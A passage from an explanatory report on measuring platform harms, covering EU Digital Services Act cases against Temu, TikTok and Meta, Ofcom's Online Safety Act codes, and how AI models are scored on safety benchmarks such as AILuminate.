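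A company can measure what its own system did despite uncertainty about the result of an election. TikTok could compare how often its feed recommended each candidate's videos with how often a chronological feed would have shown them to the same users, and estimate how much of the difference came from fake accounts. Courts and legislators would still have to decide how large a difference is tolerable, but they would have evidence about the design.

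## How the European Commission tests a risk assessment

The Commission, not the European Board, decides whether a very large platform complies with the Digital Services Act. It can open formal proceedings, demand internal documents and issue *preliminary findings*, which are charges that the company can answer after seeing the evidence. The company can then offer binding commitments, or the Commission can adopt a *non-compliance decision* with a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission has fined the marketplace Temu for a deficient risk assessment. Its findings on the design of TikTok, Instagram and Facebook are preliminary.

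### The Temu fine

On 28 May 2026 the Commission fined Temu, which belongs to the Chinese company PDD Holdings, €200 million. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists three faults in Temu's 2024 assessment:

- It relied on general information about online shopping instead of specific evidence about Temu's own service.
- It seriously underestimated how often EU consumers were likely to encounter illegal products.
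- It did not properly assess how Temu's design could spread such products, for example through recommendations and promotion by affiliated influencers.

Much of the evidence came from product tests. An independent testing organisation bought goods on the Commission's behalf and found that a "very high percentage" of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests. A high percentage of the baby toys posed medium to high risks because they contained chemicals above the legal limits or had detachable parts that could suffocate a child. Customs and market surveillance authorities also reported high rates of non-compliance in the categories they tested. The announcement does not include sample sizes or exact failure rates.

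Neither set of tests can give a failure rate for everything Temu sells, because both covered only selected categories. Customs officers also tend to open parcels that look suspicious, which raises the rate they find. But the Commission only had to show that Temu had understated the risk. Its claim that consumers are "very likely to encounter illegal items" is compatible with a fairly low failure rate. If each listing a shopper views has a 1% chance of being illegal, a shopper who views 300 has a 95% chance of seeing at least one illegal item.

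The dangerous chargers were evidence, but the breach lay in how Temu had assessed its service. If every charger had passed, the Commission would have struggled to prove that Temu underestimated the risk. It could still have objected that Temu relied on industry-wide information and neglected its influencer programme, because both faults are visible in the assessment itself. If Temu had tested the chargers itself, published the same failure rate and examined how its recommendations contributed to the risk, the case against the assessment would have largely disappeared, even though customers would have been in just as much danger.

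Article 35's duty to reduce risks matters because, if the Commission enforced only the duty to assess them, a company could comply by accurately describing a dangerous marketplace and leaving it unchanged.

### Temu's action plan and the November charges

On 26 October, the Commission accepted Temu's plan to correct its risk assessment. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026), Temu will analyse the risks of its own platform and use "reliable metrics" to measure whether its measures reduce them. It will also examine the limits of its content moderation, the effect of its recommender systems, and the ways sellers use its features to promote potentially illegal listings.

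Repeated test purchases would be a more informative metric for Temu to choose than removal totals, but it would need many of them. If the failure rate fell from 20% to 15%, Temu would have to test about 900 products before the change and another 900 afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment covering the six months to 30 November 2026. Only five weeks of that period remained when the Commission accepted the plan, so the interim assessment can provide a baseline but little evidence of whether the plan works.

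On 17 November the Commission issued preliminary findings on the mitigation measures themselves. The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026) describes three groups of alleged weaknesses:

- **Product checks.** Temu requires test reports for only a very small share of products and often doesn't check them. It classifies toys, electronics and cosmetics as high risk but does not prioritise them for physical checks. It often fails to follow up the results of spot checks.
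- **Content moderation.** Moderators look mainly at the information in a listing and at Temu's own terms, and less at whether the product is safe. The system that compares listings with known non-compliant ones doesn't focus enough on unsafe products.
- **Sanctions.** Temu can close one of a trader's stores while the others stay open, and a trader can commit many serious infringements before losing any store.

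The Commission also says that Temu did not increase inspections or the number of human moderators in line with its listings. If a marketplace inspects 10,000 products a year while its listings grow from 10 million to 20 million, the number of inspections it reports stays the same, but a listing's chance of inspection halves. The sanctions rule has a similar effect. If Temu closed a store after 20 serious infringements, a trader with five stores could commit 100 before losing the last one.

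A regulator can check these procedures without buying any chargers, so they are useful evidence about design. But checking them doesn't show how many dangerous products each weakness lets through. Requiring more test reports would achieve little if sellers forged them, much as the completed checklists at Texas City gave no assurance that workers had performed the steps. The Commission needs both procedural evidence and product tests to tell whether a change has made shoppers safer.

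Temu disagrees with the preliminary findings and says it makes significant efforts to reduce the risk of illegal products, according to AsiaOne's *EU charges Temu for not doing enough to stop illegal product sales* (2026). Its spokesperson expected an "amicable resolution". The case was still open on 26 November, when Temu made separate commitments under consumer law to end fake discounts and forced games such as "spin the wheel", according to the European Commission's *Temu commits to complying with EU consumer protection rules* (2026). If the Commission confirms its findings on mitigation, Temu could receive a second fine.

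### Three sets of findings on design

Autoplay has no safety standard comparable to those for chargers, so in its cases against social media companies the Commission has had to argue from patterns of use and from what the companies knew. The first two sets of findings in the table concern what the Commission calls addictive design. They come from the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) and *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). The third concerns repeated recommendations of similar videos, and its details come partly from Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026).

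| | TikTok, 6 February 2026 | Meta, 10 July 2026 | TikTok, 6 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications, personalised recommendations | The same four, on Instagram and Facebook | Recommendations that repeat similar material |
| Alleged gaps in the assessment | Minors' use at night; how often people open the app | Minors' use at night; how optimising reels and stories could cause excessive use | How the algorithm leads users into "rabbit holes" |
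| Evidence | Risk assessments, internal data, scientific research, expert interviews | The same kinds of evidence | Internal documents and data, about 20,000 videos, expert advice |
| Measures the Commission considers ineffective | Screen-time tools, parental controls | Screen-time tools, parental controls, links to mental health resources | Measures to diversify the feed, the "not interested" button, refreshing the feed |
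| Changes sought | Disable infinite scroll over time; effective breaks, including at night; adapt recommendations | Disable autoplay and infinite scroll by default; effective breaks; recommendations less focused on engagement | Rely more on stated preferences; stop using viewing time; make controls easier to use; test the algorithm regularly |

### Addictive design at TikTok and Meta

The alleged gaps in the assessments are relatively easy to verify. Anyone with the full TikTok report can see whether it considers how long minors use the app at night. The Commission can also check whether a company had the relevant data, as it alleges Meta did. Neither check requires proof that a particular child lost sleep because of autoplay.

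It is harder to establish whether the screen-time tools work. The Commission says that TikTok's tools are easy to dismiss and "introduce limited friction", which is a good reason to doubt them but doesn't measure their effect. It makes a stronger claim about the effect of Meta's tools, which it says "do not lead to a meaningful reduction" in use. The Commission examined Meta's internal data but has published no figure for the reduction.

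A disagreement over whether a measure is "ineffective" can also be about how much effect is enough. The plaintiffs' expert in the US lawsuits estimates that TikTok's tools save minors about 10 minutes on weekdays. If that is right, the tools have some effect, and the question is whether 10 minutes is enough. Article 35 requires effective measures but sets no minimum reduction. The Commission could make its position much clearer by publishing the effect it found and explaining why it is not enough.

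The Commission argues that parental controls depend on parents having the time and skill to set them up, and the very low take-up of Snap's parental controls supports this. A default setting reaches far more people, but the Commission also criticises Meta's default screen-time tools for teenagers because users can easily dismiss them.

TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them "through every means available" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). That reply disputes the description of the platform. A product experiment showing what happens to night-time use when the tools are switched on would be more persuasive.

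### TikTok's rabbit holes

*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators for the November findings deliberately chose videos that were neither illegal nor against TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips and the weight-loss trend known as "SkinnyTok". A count of violations among these videos would have been zero. The alleged harm comes from repetition, and officials spoke of chains of hundreds or even thousands of similar videos.

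*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk assessment. In it, TikTok accepts that repeatedly viewing some material, which it calls "Concentrated Content", may harm well-being even when the videos are allowed. But TikTok rated this risk together with extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges, as one broad category. It rated severity as medium-high, probability as likely and residual risk as medium. A reader can't tell how much repetition contributed to any of these ratings.

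A more basic flaw is that TikTok's evidence for the residual rating doesn't measure repetition. TikTok cited removals of videos that broke its policies on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But its main safeguard against repetition, called *dispersion*, is supposed to avoid showing a series of similar videos that don't break the rules. Isola points out that removals therefore don't measure whether someone is still shown a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok also didn't state how much repetition it tolerates.

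A measure that matches the safeguard would start from the chance, *p*, that a video about a sensitive theme is followed by another on that theme. If *p* stays constant, the average length of an unbroken run is

1 ÷ (1 − *p*)

With *p* at 90%, the average run is 10 videos. If dispersion reduces *p* to 80%, the average falls to five, although the number of removals may not change. The Commission alleges that the feed recommends more of a theme as a user interacts with it, so *p* would probably rise during a run. A full test would therefore have to estimate *p* at several points. Counting only unbroken runs would miss a feed that inserts an unrelated video after every third clip about weight loss, so the company should also report the theme's share of each user's feed.

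TikTok may already have the data to estimate the effect of dispersion. Martin recounts a Bloomberg report on an internal review, according to which TikTok kept about 10% of its users in a control group that didn't receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Comparing the control group with other users could show how much the changes reduced repetition, though not whether they would have saved him. His death also illustrates the ethical objection to long holdout groups, since TikTok was withholding changes it had designed to protect users.

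The Commission says that TikTok's existing controls don't break the loops. Refreshing the feed helps only briefly. The "not interested" button stops working after a while, which the Commission attributes to an algorithm that gives viewing time more weight than a user's stated choice. Viewing time is an ambiguous signal because a teenager may linger on a distressing video out of interest, shock or worry. If TikTok relied more on stated preferences, it would have to find out whether enough people state them.

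Officials kept their testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from judging how strong the evidence is. For example, if the 20,000 videos came from test accounts, the clustering formula with a correlation of 0.1 gives an effective sample size of about 960 videos for 100 accounts and about 6,900 for 1,000. After the investigation, the Commission could disclose the number of accounts and the variation between them without revealing how its scripts behave. TikTok has the right to examine the investigation file and reply before any final decision.

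TikTok called these findings "fundamentally inaccurate" too, and said it gives users direct control over what they see, according to Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. The Commission and TikTok could both test whether users have that control by pressing "not interested" on a theme and recording how often it returns over the following week.

### Under-13s and other breaches

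On 29 April 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings about children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2026) reports that the Commission called Meta's risk assessment "incomplete and arbitrary". The Commission objected that Meta had not adequately considered outside evidence about how many young children use its services and how vulnerable they are. As in the Temu case, it compared the company's account of a risk with outside evidence.

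For under-13s, that comparison matters because the company's own records can understate the problem. A 12-year-old who claims to be 18 appears in the records as an adult, so a count based on declared ages will miss the children who got past the age check. Better age checks would reduce their number, but estimating how many remain requires a source that doesn't depend on declared ages. The Commission has similarly criticised Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos for their risk assessments and for relying on users to declare their age.

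Some other cases concern breaches that have little to do with the quality of a risk assessment. On 24 July, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's accounts for minors fell short of the required safety standards. IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that minors can make their accounts public, and that TikTok can then recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user. A regulator can check that setting directly, without estimating how often strangers misuse it. The Commission fined X in December 2025 over misleading verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. Counting every fine would overstate how often the Commission has reached a final decision on a risk assessment.

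### The objection that the law is too vague

Julian Morgan argues in Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) that the Commission's case against Meta has a weak legal basis. Under the principle of legality, an authority may punish someone only for breaking a rule whose requirements were clear and foreseeable. Articles 34 and 35 don't define addictive design or mention autoplay or infinite scroll. Morgan doubts that Meta could have inferred from them that it had to disable autoplay by default.

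Morgan considers the evidence on compulsive use substantive and doesn't dispute the harm. He objects that the Commission has not issued guidelines on addictive design, although Article 35 allows it to issue guidelines on particular risks after public consultation. It did publish guidelines on protecting minors under a separate article. Morgan expects the lack of comparable guidance on addictive design to count heavily against the Commission in court.

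The objection is more convincing against the proposed changes than against the criticism of the assessments. A company told to assess effects on children's well-being could foresee that it should look at how long children use its app at night, especially since the Act's preamble mentions designs that may cause addictive behaviour. It could much less easily foresee that it must switch autoplay off by default rather than, say, after an hour or at midnight. The Commission presents these changes as examples, so Meta could propose something else, but it would still have to guess how much improvement the Commission would accept.

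A broadly worded law can still be enforced. EU competition law, for example, bans the abuse of a dominant position without listing every form that abuse can take. But companies can consult decades of judgments on that ban and very few on Articles 34 and 35. Guidelines would help with both the legal and the measurement problems if they named indicators such as night-time use and explained what evidence of effectiveness the Commission expects.

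In 2025, the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, rejected Amazon's challenge to its designation as a very large platform. By Morgan's account, the court treated systemic risk as large-scale risk to society and declined to adopt the quantifiable criteria used in financial regulation. Amazon has appealed and the Commission has cross-appealed, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026). The dispute is about designation, so the judgment doesn't settle how thorough a risk assessment must be or which design changes the Commission can demand.

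Because the law sets no numerical limit on a marketplace's share of dangerous products, the marketplace can't defend itself, and the Commission can't prove a breach, by citing that share alone. Both have to argue about whether the company's estimate was reasonable and its measures were adequate.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said when announcing the Meta findings that the Act "provides a clear framework" for holding platforms accountable for addictive design. She was speaking four days before Morgan's article appeared, and didn't explain how a company could derive a ban on default autoplay from the text. The Commission has since proposed more specific laws. The KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026, would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children, Martin reports. The Digital Fairness Act followed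 on 11 November, and Isola had expected it to require controls for switching off features such as autoplay. Companies could cite these proposals as evidence that current law lacks such rules, though the Commission could reply that a specific rule only makes an existing general duty easier to enforce.

Courts may not soon decide whether Articles 34 and 35 allow the Commission to order a redesign. Morgan notes that the Commission took about 17 months to go from preliminary findings to a final decision against X. At that pace, it would decide the addictive design cases against TikTok in July 2027 and Meta in December 2027. The Temu fine took only ten months, a pace that would move those decisions to December 2026 and May 2027. Any appeals would come later. Morgan suspects that the Commission is really seeking leverage to negotiate a redesign. If the companies offer binding commitments instead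 of fighting the charges, users could get a changed feed sooner, but no court would have ruled on whether the Commission can order one.

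## What the UK Online Safety Act requires and measures

British law is clearer than EU law about what a provider must do to comply, a question that TikTok and Meta are disputing with the European Commission. Ofcom publishes codes of practice that recommend specific measures, and a provider that carries out all the relevant ones is treated as meeting the corresponding safety duties. The drawback is that a provider can comply without showing that its measures reduced any harm.

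### From "safe by design" to a code of practice

Section 1 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* states the aim that services be "safe by design", and later sections turn it into duties. For illegal content on a service where users share material, the provider must:

1. carry out a "suitable and sufficient" risk assessment, and a separate one for children if they are likely to use the service
2. take proportionate measures in the service's design or operation to keep users from encountering the most serious illegal content, and to "effectively mitigate and manage" the risks it has identified
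3. run proportionate systems that keep such content up for as short a time as possible, and take down illegal content swiftly once it knows about it
4. assess the risks again before any significant change to the service's design or operation

The assessment has to cover the service's algorithms, features and business model, and how quickly and widely content can spread. Besides counting clips that promote fake investment funds, the provider of the short-video app would have to consider whether its tool for messaging strangers helps the people behind those clips.

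Whether a measure is proportionate depends on the findings of the assessment and on the provider's size and capacity. Ofcom's *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024) estimates that the Act could cover more than 100,000 services, and a hobby forum can't take all the measures that YouTube can. Ofcom therefore bases many of its measures on whether a provider rates its own risk of each harm as low, medium or high. This gives providers a reason to choose a low rating, because they may then be expected to take fewer measures.

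Providers may use alternatives to the codes. The government's *Explanatory memorandum* to recent code amendments says that those that do must be able to demonstrate "equivalent effectiveness", while those that follow every relevant measure automatically get the protection of section 49 of the Act, known to lawyers as a *safe harbour*. A company with an unusual but better safeguard therefore has to prove more than a competitor that follows the code.

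### Safety data from recommender tests

Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (consolidated draft, June 2026) includes a measure that uses companies' own product experiments to check for harm. It applies to providers that test changes to a content recommender system on their live service and have a medium or high risk of at least two of nine kinds of illegal harm. These include terrorism, hate, child sexual abuse images, and content encouraging suicide or serious self-harm. Fraud and grooming are not among the nine, so the measure would not apply to the video app if those were its only serious risks.

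For each version of the recommender in a test, the provider should record:

- how many items its moderators judged illegal after a complaint made during the test
- how many times users saw each of those items (*impressions*)
- how many different users saw each item (*reach*)
- how the version works, and which version the company decided to use

The test has to run long enough for complaints to arrive. Staff who develop recommender systems should have access to the log and consult it when they plan later changes. Providers may count breaches of their own terms instead of illegal items if the terms cover the relevant harms. They may also include complaints from outside the UK.

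This is much better than comparing complaint totals, because one upheld complaint brings all of a clip's views into the count, whichever version of the feed showed it. But it misses clips that nobody reports. Suppose both versions show the reported clips 9,000 times, but the new one also revives old hate clips and shows them 5,000 times to people who agree with them and don't report them. The log would show no difference, although exposure had risen by more than half. Labelling a random sample of views from each group would find the extra clips, and the code allows "equivalent" measures of this kind.

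Raw totals can also mislead when the groups differ in size. Ofcom's *Service design and user choice*, which explains the measure, says that some companies use *multi-arm bandit* tests. In these tests, software keeps moving users to whichever version performs best on a chosen metric, such as clicks. A test might end like this, where a user-day is one person using one version for one day:

| | Current ranking | New ranking |
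|---|---|---|
| User-days | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Impressions of illegal items | 150 | 900 |
| Impressions per 1,000 user-days | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The new ranking has six times as many illegal impressions but a rate one-third lower. Reach can't show whether the same people saw several illegal clips, because the log records it separately for each item.

Ofcom aimed the measure at small changes, since the Act already requires a new risk assessment before a significant change. Some services make hundreds of small changes every week, and Ofcom was concerned that together they could leave users more exposed. Testing each change separately is likely to miss a gradual rise in exposure. A long-term holdout group could detect it, but the measure doesn't require one.

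The measure also excludes systems that recommend products or suggest people to connect with, such as Facebook's "People You May Know". Ofcom addresses friend suggestions through a design rule instead. By default, services with a high risk of grooming, and large services with a medium risk, should not suggest children's accounts to other users or new contacts to children.

Ofcom's measure on recording test data applies only to companies that already run tests. The children's charity NSPCC wanted it to cover every large service with several risks, while Google, Meta and Snap warned Ofcom against discouraging testing. LinkedIn asked to collect the data only periodically, because many of the changes it tests never launch. Ofcom refused, reasoning that engineers can still learn from a rejected version which designs spread illegal content.

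The most serious omission is that a company can record that a new version spreads more illegal content and still launch it. The NSPCC, the Molly Rose Foundation (a suicide prevention charity) and the Integrity Institute (a group of platform safety professionals) all raised this concern. The Integrity Institute's response to Ofcom explained that changes which reduce exposure to harmful content typically also reduce engagement, so a regulator needs to know how companies make the trade-off. The log, which Ofcom has powers to demand, would at least preserve evidence of it. A manager who launched a version after seeing, for example, a 20% rise in exposure to terrorist content would find it hard to argue that the result was unforeseeable.

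Researchers at Swansea University said there was too little evidence for the premise that recommender systems spread illegal content widely. Most studies concern material that is harmful but legal. Ofcom replied that illegal content which moderators haven't yet found probably spreads in the same way as this material. That is plausible, but it is an inference that could now be tested with the logs.

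### Checking that children's protections work

Recommender tests cover only changes to feeds. A large service with several kinds of risk should also have an internal monitoring function that gives "independent assurance" that its safeguards in general remain effective. This function reports to the company's governing body or an audit committee, and an existing internal audit team can do the work. Ofcom's children's code contains a parallel measure for content harmful to children.

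The code doesn't define "effective" or name a figure to report, so the value of the monitoring depends on what the team decides to check. For example, the defaults against grooming stop strangers from messaging children. Suppose a million children use the video app, 800,000 of them gave their real age, and 10% of those 800,000 have switched the protection off. An auditor who checks whether the accounts of declared children started with the right settings will find 100% compliance, but only 720,000 of the million children have the protection. Asking a random sample of children whether strangers had messaged them that week would come closer to measuring the harm, although it would also miss some cases.

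Some of the gap came from the measure itself, which applied only to services that already had a way to determine users' ages, even one as weak as asking for a date of birth. Age-check companies warned Ofcom that this gave services a reason not to introduce anything better. In November 2026 Ofcom decided that services covered by the measure should either apply the protections to all users or use highly effective age checks to find out who needs them.

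Size also limits which services the monitoring measure covers. Ofcom treats a service as large only once it has 7 million UK users, so a service with 6 million could have a high risk of grooming and still fall outside the measure. 5Rights Foundation (2024), a children's rights charity, objected to this threshold, calling companies of that size "behemoths", and proposed 2 million instead.

Early results suggest that many companies had little to monitor against. Ofcom's *Online Safety in 2025* (2025) reviewed the first risk assessments. According to WiredGov's *Ofcom publishes first post-OSA assessment of the tech sector*, around two-thirds did not name anyone responsible for the assessment, and many gave only a limited explanation of how the provider knew its safeguards worked.

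### The argument over removal and design

Critics had predicted weak incentives of this kind before the codes took effect. Ofcom's *Our approach to developing Codes measures* summarises their objections. Several groups said the draft codes dealt with harm mainly after it had happened. The Online Safety Act Network, which brings together campaigners and experts on the law, wanted more attention to safety at the design and early testing stages. It also pointed out that a provider could identify a risk, find no measure for it in the code, do nothing and still count as compliant. It proposed a general measure for providers to address every risk in their assessments, especially those arising from features.

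Others feared that companies would drop safeguards that went beyond the code. Some companies disliked the safe harbour too. Airbnb argued that prescriptive measures could lead providers to choose a listed option because it was legally safer, even if another option was more effective.

After Ofcom published the final version in December 2024, 5Rights Foundation's *Holes not fixed* complained that it still relied on moderation and reporting tools. The charity also objected that the largest and riskiest companies would not always have to include product-test results in their risk assessments. A company could therefore hold a log of harmful test results while its risk assessment relied on other evidence.

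Glitch, a charity that campaigns against online abuse, examined the codes through what it calls a design justice lens, asking how racism and sexism shape people's experience of online harm. It was among the groups that asked Ofcom for more measures to protect women and girls. The recommender log can't show unequal exposure because it doesn't record who saw the illegal items. A new ranking could halve total exposure to threats while doubling it for Black women, and the log would show only an improvement.

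The text of the code partly supports the critics. Of the 44 measures in the June 2026 draft, 27 concern content moderation or complaints, and only six concern recommender systems, default settings or user controls. But that count, like the tally of Instagram's safety tools, weights every measure equally. Some moderation also happens before anyone is harmed. *Hash matching* compares an upload with digital fingerprints of known illegal images and can stop it from appearing. Ofcom's children's code, set out in *Protecting children from harms online* (2025), also includes measures on configuring algorithms to protect children.

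Ofcom defended itself mainly on legal grounds. Parliament created the safe harbour, so Ofcom can't remove it. The Act also requires each measure to be proportionate to the risk, and clear and detailed enough for providers to know what it involves. Ofcom said a general instruction to address all risks would fail both tests, because nobody could say when a provider had complied or estimate what compliance would cost. It added that some measures do specify an outcome and leave the method to the provider. It also said that waiting for a more ambitious code would have delayed protections already supported by evidence.

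The legal argument is convincing against the Network's general measure but much weaker against specific rules on design. For example, Ofcom could recommend that a provider not launch a recommender change that clearly increases exposure to illegal content unless a senior manager records why the benefits justify it. Such a rule would be at least as clear as the existing instruction to keep a log. Ofcom would still need evidence that the rule's benefits outweigh its costs, and much of that evidence is in the companies' test results. Collecting a sample of the logs would therefore be a sensible first step towards a stronger measure.

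The first priority listed in the UK government's *Final Statement of Strategic Priorities for Online Safety*, to which Ofcom must have regard, is safety by design "to stop more harm occurring in the first place".

### New measures in 2026

The first illegal content codes took effect in March 2025 and the children's code in July. In June 2025, Ofcom proposed further measures, two of which it brought forward: hash matching for intimate images shared without consent, and plans for handling a surge of illegal content in a crisis. According to Ofcom's *Online safety regulatory documents*, the codes for services where users share content changed on 30 September 2026 and again in early November.

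Ofcom announced the remaining decisions on 16 November in an update to its *Statement* (2025) on additional safety measures. Besides the stricter age checks against grooming, it recommends that certain services:

- use technology that can detect child sexual abuse images nobody has identified before
- use hash matching to find terrorist content
- ban users who share child sexual abuse material
- take action to remove illegal content from children's recommender feeds

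These measures still have to go through Parliament. Most of them concern finding illegal items or punishing the people who share them, so they only partly answer the critics. The measure on children's feeds is closer to what the critics wanted, because it concerns what the system promotes, but it still wouldn't cover a stream of individually harmless clips that keeps a child awake. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on using detection technology against a broader range of harms.

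Some changes came through public pressure. In March 2026, Ofcom demanded "an end to product testing on children". The law already required platforms to assess the risks of significant updates before launch. Ofcom's *Online safety industry bulletin March 2026* (2026) explains that the regulator told platforms to notify it when they had done so. A notification proves only that an assessment exists, but it gives Ofcom a chance to read the assessment before harm occurs. Ofcom (2026) announced that Snap, Meta and Roblox had agreed by May to new protections against grooming. TikTok and YouTube had not explained how they would make their feeds safe for children, and Ofcom stepped up its scrutiny of both.

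### Enforcement against missing safeguards

By December 2025, Ofcom had opened investigations into 92 services and issued three fines, according to MLex's *Tech platforms' online safety risk mitigation examined in UK watchdog's report* (2025). More than half of the UK's 100 most popular adult services had introduced age checks. That figure measures how many services adopted a safeguard, but not how many children still get past it or move to sites without one.

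In September 2026, Ofcom fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and another £30,000 for ignoring a legally binding request for information. An investigator can establish that checks are missing by visiting the site, without finding a child who had watched a particular video. The site has since introduced checks. Later that month, Ofcom opened an investigation into whether Aylo, which runs Pornhub, was meeting its duty to keep children from encountering pornography. Measuring how often a site's checks fail is harder than establishing that it has none.

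X now reports to Ofcom every quarter on how it handles user reports of suspected hate and terrorist content. Ofcom published an update on the first quarterly report in October 2026, along with news of a separate investigation into X's chatbot, Grok. Quarterly figures can show whether X's handling of user reports is improving, but they are a much weaker measure of how far such content spreads before someone reports it. They would be more useful alongside a random sample of views.

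Counting fines also overstates the pressure on companies. Ofcom's online safety director, Oliver Griffiths, told a House of Lords committee in a letter, *Online Safety Act* (2026), that fines could be particularly difficult to recover from overseas sites with no UK assets. Ofcom can ask a court to cut off a site's income or block it, but only while the site is still breaking the rules. A site that blocks UK visitors can therefore leave its fine unpaid and reopen to them later. Griffiths suggested allowing court orders for non-payment alone and against sites that could easily return.

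### The planned ban for under-16s

After its consultation "Growing up in an online world", the government announced plans on 15 June 2026 to go beyond Ofcom's codes by banning under-16s from social media and restricting certain high-risk features. It published more details on 17 July. Ofcom said in *Government announces social media ban for under 16s* (2026) that it would work with ministers as the detailed regulations were developed. Griffiths later warned providers, in *Safety duties remain in force and Ofcom expects full compliance* (2026), that the plans did not affect their existing obligations.

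The plan's ban would reduce the number of children using a service, while its restrictions on features would reduce the chance that using it harms them. The ban would also make harm to under-16s harder to measure because company records would miss children who lied about their age, as with under-13s on Facebook and Instagram. Those who claimed to be adults would also lose the default protections for children.

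### Detailed measures and open duties

The EU's Digital Services Act lets very large platforms choose their own mitigation measures, and the Commission decides afterwards whether they were effective. If the video app blocks messages from strangers to children by default but most teenagers switch the protection off, the provider could still be following Ofcom's measure correctly in the UK, because the code allows children to change the setting. In the EU, the Commission could argue that the measure was ineffective, but the provider would not have known in advance how many teenagers switching it off would be too many.

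Part of the difference comes from whom the laws cover. The EU's duties on systemic risk apply to a few dozen companies with large legal and research teams, while Ofcom's codes also have to work for small forums. That is a good reason to give small services a precise list of measures, but a weaker reason to let TikTok or YouTube comply without evidence of results.

The UK also makes less information public than the EU. Very large platforms in the EU must publish their risk assessments, while the UK Act requires a public summary from the largest search services and from "Category 1" services. LexBlog's *UK Online Safety Update* (2026) explains that Category 1 includes services with a content recommender system and more than 34 million monthly UK users, as well as some with more than 7 million. The European assessments contain few useful measurements, but outsiders have been able to compare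 them and point out what is missing.

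## Testing AI models one answer at a time

AI developers publish many more test results than social media companies do. Most of their figures on misuse come from a simple procedure. A tester sends the model a fixed set of harmful requests and records the answers. A person or, more often, another AI model then judges whether each answer breaks a written rule. The result is the *attack success rate*:

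attack success rate = harmful answers ÷ harmful requests sent

If a model gives harmful answers to 30 of 1,000 requests, its harmful response rate is 3%. Some developers instead report the other 97% as a refusal rate or harmless response rate. This test estimates the chance that an attempt at misuse succeeds, but not how many attempts people make.

### From hazard categories to a grade

One widely used test is AILuminate, from the nonprofit industry consortium MLCommons. Its first version, described in *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), covers 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, self-harm, hate, privacy and unqualified professional advice. Contractors wrote the prompts to imitate people with malicious or vulnerable intent but no expert skill, and spread them evenly across the categories. MLCommons reports over 24,000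 prompts per language. Half are public for practice, and the rest are kept private for the official test.

Several AI models judge the answers together. MLCommons keeps the judges' identities secret because a developer who had the same judges could use them to filter its model's answers and get a perfect score without a perfectly safe model. The share of violating answers determines the grade, mostly by comparison with a reference score. MLCommons bases the reference on the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, using the worse of their scores.

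| Grade | Violating answers | If the reference score is 2% | Systems with this grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of all answers | Up to 0.1% | 0 |
| Very Good | At most half the reference | Up to 1% | 4 |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference | 1% to 3% | 8 |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference | 3% to 6% | 2 |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference | 6% or more | 1 |

The last column counts the systems listed in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. These are 2024 models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the grades are now mainly of historical interest. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports a total of 109 models benchmarked across the AILuminate family of tests. A separate draft test covers *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and identifies models only by number. Stanford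 HAI reports that nearly every model scored worse under these attacks, some by a full grade or more.

A relative grade can change while the model stays the same. A model with 1% violating answers gets "Very Good" against a 2% reference. If small open models improve and the reference falls to 0.6%, the same model gets "Fair". The underlying percentages are therefore better for tracking safety over time.

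### The strengths of a fixed test, and how it wears out

Fixed tests take little human work because software sends the requests and grades most of the answers. A developer can repeat them after every update and give every model the same requests. The results are also statistically precise. With 12,000 prompts and a violation rate of 1%, the 95% interval for sampling error is about 0.82% to 1.18%.

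Testing a model one answer at a time is precise enough to reveal a decline that incident reports would probably miss. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, gives a harmless response rate of 94.67% on harmful requests in seven languages, compared with 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Anthropic traced most of the difference to requests about illegal substances.

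Those figures are for the model alone. On Anthropic's consumer site, where the company puts standing instructions before each conversation, Fable 5.1's rate was 99.53%. The share of harmful answers fell from 5.33% to 0.47%, a factor of about eleven, with no change to the model. A published rate means little unless the developer states which configuration it tested.

Old tests stop distinguishing between models. In HELM Safety, which combines several older benchmarks, most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1, according to Stanford HAI. OpenAI also found its standard tests too easy and added difficult conversations based on real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on these conversations don't represent average traffic, because OpenAI chose cases that its existing models handled badly.

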